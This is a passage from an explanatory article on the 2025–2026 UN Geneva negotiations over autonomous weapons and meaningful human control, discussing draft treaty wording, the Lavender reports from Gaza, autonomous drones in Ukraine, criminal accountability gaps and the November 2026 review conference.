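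The definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. On the last day the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that it depends on what a weapon can do, not what its makers designed it for, according to a United Nations transcript. If officers have picked out a particular enemy formation, a weapon that attacks only that formation can fall outside the definition. If they set the weapon to attack tanks in general and it selects which ones, it is an autonomous weapon.

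The December draft then listed measures to ensure human control.

**A responsible chain of command** adds little that is new, since armies already have one, but it means every weapon has an officer above it who can be asked about its use. Campaigners wanted the text to make clear that the chain must always consist of people.

A person has to assess whether the way the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets complies with the law. The draft did not specify when, so a commander could do this hours before the attack, which Article 36's original formula would not have allowed. The draft also required "due regard for ethical considerations", but the final report does not.

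**Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks.** These limits do the most to make control possible without anyone watching. A commander can check a 2 km by 2 km square for civilians shortly before a ten-minute attack, but she cannot check a 50 km by 50 km square, which is 625 times as large, or be sure that nobody will enter it over six hours. The draft gave no figures, so an army could formally comply while setting limits too loose to help.

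The ICRC also wanted to restore an earlier restriction limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. The bus may be a lawful target while they are aboard, but a weapon that still lists the bus as a target the next day could kill ordinary passengers.

The weapon must not change the limits of its mission without human intervention, for instance by learning during the operation. This rule would have prevented some of the cases that worried Matthias, in which a machine's learning puts it beyond anyone's control. But France listed the rule among the elements missing from the final report, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

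**The ability to intervene.** States should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Under this wording, a drone that nobody can deactivate would comply if it blew itself up after 20 minutes. That limits how long the drone can do harm, but an operator who sees a school bus drive into the area cannot stop the drone from attacking it.

**Training and testing.** States should test weapons in realistic conditions, train commanders and operators in what the weapons can and cannot do, and guard against automation bias. Training helps less if the enemy has tampered with the weapon's data. An essay from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, warns that operators can then make the right decision based on false information.

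**Responsibility stays with people.** The draft declared that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This stops an army from blaming its software but does not establish which person is responsible, or that anyone is. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the March session that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That goes slightly too far, because a commander who knowingly launches a weapon she cannot control can still be held accountable, but it is right about a commander who was wrongly told she could control the weapon.

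The draft also required states to investigate incidents through effective "internal mechanisms". An army that investigates itself provides weak accountability, especially if the victims are foreign civilians with no right to question it.

By September, delegates were describing the central requirement as "control and human judgment", without the words "context-appropriate". Italy noted that people may exercise this control and judgment directly or indirectly. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it does not require constant, direct human control at every stage or create a new legal standard. Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on how to apply human control. According to another Lieber Institute essay, the report does little more than restate existing law.

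### The dispute over four words

The September deletions included four words that had been removed before. An earlier draft had required that a weapon's effects be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. The December draft left this requirement out, and Human Rights Watch asked for it back because it considered these qualities essential to meaningful control. The words reappeared in the July 2026 draft.

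A weapon is predictable if its users know what it will do in given conditions, and reliable if it consistently does what they expect. Its effects are traceable if an investigator can work back from a strike to the data, settings and decisions behind it. They are explainable if someone can tell why the weapon selected one target over another.

On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the four terms as agreed legal language or interpret them the same way, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He added clarifications to try to save them. The United Arab Emirates had questioned how predictable and reliable a weapon would have to be, and France, Australia and Singapore wanted to restore a qualifier such as "adequately", according to another United Nations transcript. The final report dropped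 all four terms. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening widely supported parts of the text, but does not say who demanded this deletion.

One can reasonably object to the word "explainable". A ship's defence system might recognise incoming missiles almost perfectly using a neural network that nobody can explain, and it would be odd to forbid the crew to use that system. Nobody wants an unreliable weapon, so the same objection does not apply to "reliable".

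The loss of the word "predictable" may matter least. The drafts separately prohibited using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and the chair reported that the final text is still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's expected effects. The loss of "traceable" matters more, because if a drone hits a bus and keeps no usable record, a court may never learn whether the software made a mistake, an officer drew the search area carelessly, or someone put buses on the target list.

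### Gaza: a person approves every target

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man.

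At that pace an officer could review 180 names in an hour, and about 18 of them would be wrong if the 10% figure is right. Checking for a man's voice or name would catch an error only when the software had picked a woman.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition.

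The two accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but less than they seem to over the checks, because an army can require a thorough check while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. Records of how long officers took and how many names they rejected would do much to settle the matter, but an outside forum would need access to them.

If the officers' account is accurate, this practice fails the strictest formulas for human control. An officer took a positive action before each attack, as Article 36 demanded, but lacked the adequate information about the target that it also demanded. The officer was much like the person who presses a button when a light bulb goes on. Under the American formula, the army could argue that 20 seconds was appropriate in the circumstances, and critics would have no fixed standard by which to dispute this.

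The Geneva text would not apply to Lavender, because people chose to drop the bombs and the system did not select and engage targets by itself. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore fail to cover the kind of system in which human approval is most likely to be a formality.

### Ukraine: nobody picks the target

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots, so developers have built drones that can finish an attack without their pilots. In the simplest version, the pilot picks out a vehicle on the video feed and the drone follows it for the last few hundred metres. A person has still chosen the target, and all three formulas allow this.

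Other drones appear to select targets without human help. In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported the developer's claim that Ukraine's Saker Scout drones had found and attacked targets this way on a small scale. They were built to attack vehicles such as tanks, so they can kill crews whom no person chose to target. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that uses AI to search for and select targets. Neither report is strong evidence alone, because a manufacturer has a reason to make its product sound advanced and an army has a reason to make its enemy sound reckless. But by 2026 delegates in Geneva were treating the use of autonomous weapons as a fact, and the requirement that a human approve every lethal attack is "effectively dead", according to one essay from the Lieber Institute.

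A drone that searches for tanks along an emptied front line is one of the easier cases to defend, because tanks are military targets and there may be few civilians nearby. But both armies use tanks of Soviet design, and a drone that confuses them will kill a crew on its own side.

An autonomous drone used where jamming cuts its radio link would fail Article 36's original test but could pass the American review. The ICRC's limits are harder to apply, because the ICRC wants someone to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, which jamming makes impossible. Only limits set before launch, such as a small search area and a timer, still work without a radio link. Whether the drone is under meaningful human control then depends on how much its commander knew about the area and how well its software was tested.

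### Does existing law leave a gap?

Russia and the United States hold that existing law is enough. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians and indiscriminate weapons, and require attackers to take precautions, whatever technology they use. Russia told delegates in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The legal news service Jurist reported that most governments at the November conference disagreed, because the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. In March 2026, ThePrint reported that In den Bosch had told Reuters that some states also want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability.

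The supposed gap is mainly one of criminal law. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy tanks, and it mistakes a school bus for an armoured vehicle. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, she is guilty of the war crime of attacking civilians only if she meant to attack them, and neither she nor the programmer did. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough when it tried Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, but the International Criminal Court's general rule requires intent and knowledge. The lawyer Marta Bo argued in 2021 that this rule leaves out people who launch an autonomous weapon knowing that it might hit civilians.

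Part of this gap existed before autonomous weapons. A pilot who bombs a bus after an honest and reasonable mistake commits no crime either. But a court can ask the pilot what she saw and why she believed the bus was a military vehicle, whereas in the drone's case nobody held any belief about it.

Defenders of the existing law answer that commanders are already liable for more than they intend. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict a military commander if:

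1. forces under her effective control committed crimes
2. she knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them
3. she did not take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have them investigated.

This is attractive because the "should have known" standard would not require a prosecutor to prove that the commander wanted anyone to die. If test reports showed that the drone confused buses with armoured vehicles, and she launched it near a school without reading them, the doctrine seems meant for commanders like her.

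*Mind the Gap*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch report, argues that a commander may be unable to foresee what an autonomous weapon will do or to stop it in time, and can't punish it afterwards. Its main objection is that command responsibility makes commanders answer for crimes their subordinates commit, and a machine cannot commit a crime because it has no intentions.

Some lawyers reply that the drone is a weapon, not a subordinate, so launching it is the commander's own act. This description is more natural, but it means the prosecutor has to prove what the commander herself intended, which was the original difficulty. Treating the drone as a subordinate does not make the doctrine work either, because there is then no crime for the commander to answer for.

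Command responsibility is also hard to prove when the subordinates are human. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The majority thought the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties of commanding troops in another country. An officer whose drone had lost its radio link might make a similar argument.

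The doctrine still works when a person misuses the weapon. If a lieutenant deliberately sets a drone to attack a village and his colonel lets it happen, the lieutenant has committed a crime and the colonel is responsible as his superior. The gap also narrows after the first mistake. A commander who learns that a drone has hit a bus and sends out the same model the next morning with the same settings can't claim she had no warning, though a prosecutor might still struggle to prove intent.

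States could close much of the remaining gap by making it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly. Detailed rules would also help here, because it is hard to prove what a commander intended but fairly easy to prove that she set no perimeter or used an untested weapon. The vaguer the measures in the Geneva text, the harder it will be for prosecutors to prove such failures.

If a state's armed forces break the laws of war, the state must in any case make reparation, and this generally requires no proof that a commander had criminal intent. Reparation may help the families, but it does not settle who should have kept the drone away from the school.

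### November 2026

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations on a binding agreement, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. In November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that backed a binding agreement or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, and its review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after opposition from military powers including the United States and Russia.

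The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. States will not decide whether it is binding until they have drafted it. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

The compromise gives governments a reason to keep talking, but postponing the question of legal force also affects the drafting. States may accept stricter wording if they expect it to be voluntary, and then refuse to make it binding. States that fear a treaty may weaken the text in case it becomes one. Austria complained that a few delegations had done this with last-minute changes in September.

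The United States and China also discussed human control that month, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks.

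Even a written version would have needed to define "involved", which could describe an officer who studies a target for an hour, one who approves it in 20 seconds, or one who launched the drone that morning. China has used broad language before. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China's position in Geneva commits rhetorically to human control but leaves ample room for interpretation. In a 2022 paper, for example, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started, a feature few armies would want anyway.

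Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. Like the Shenzhen agreement, this was not a treaty, but other governments could quote the written account to Washington. They have only Bessent's description of the Shenzhen agreement.
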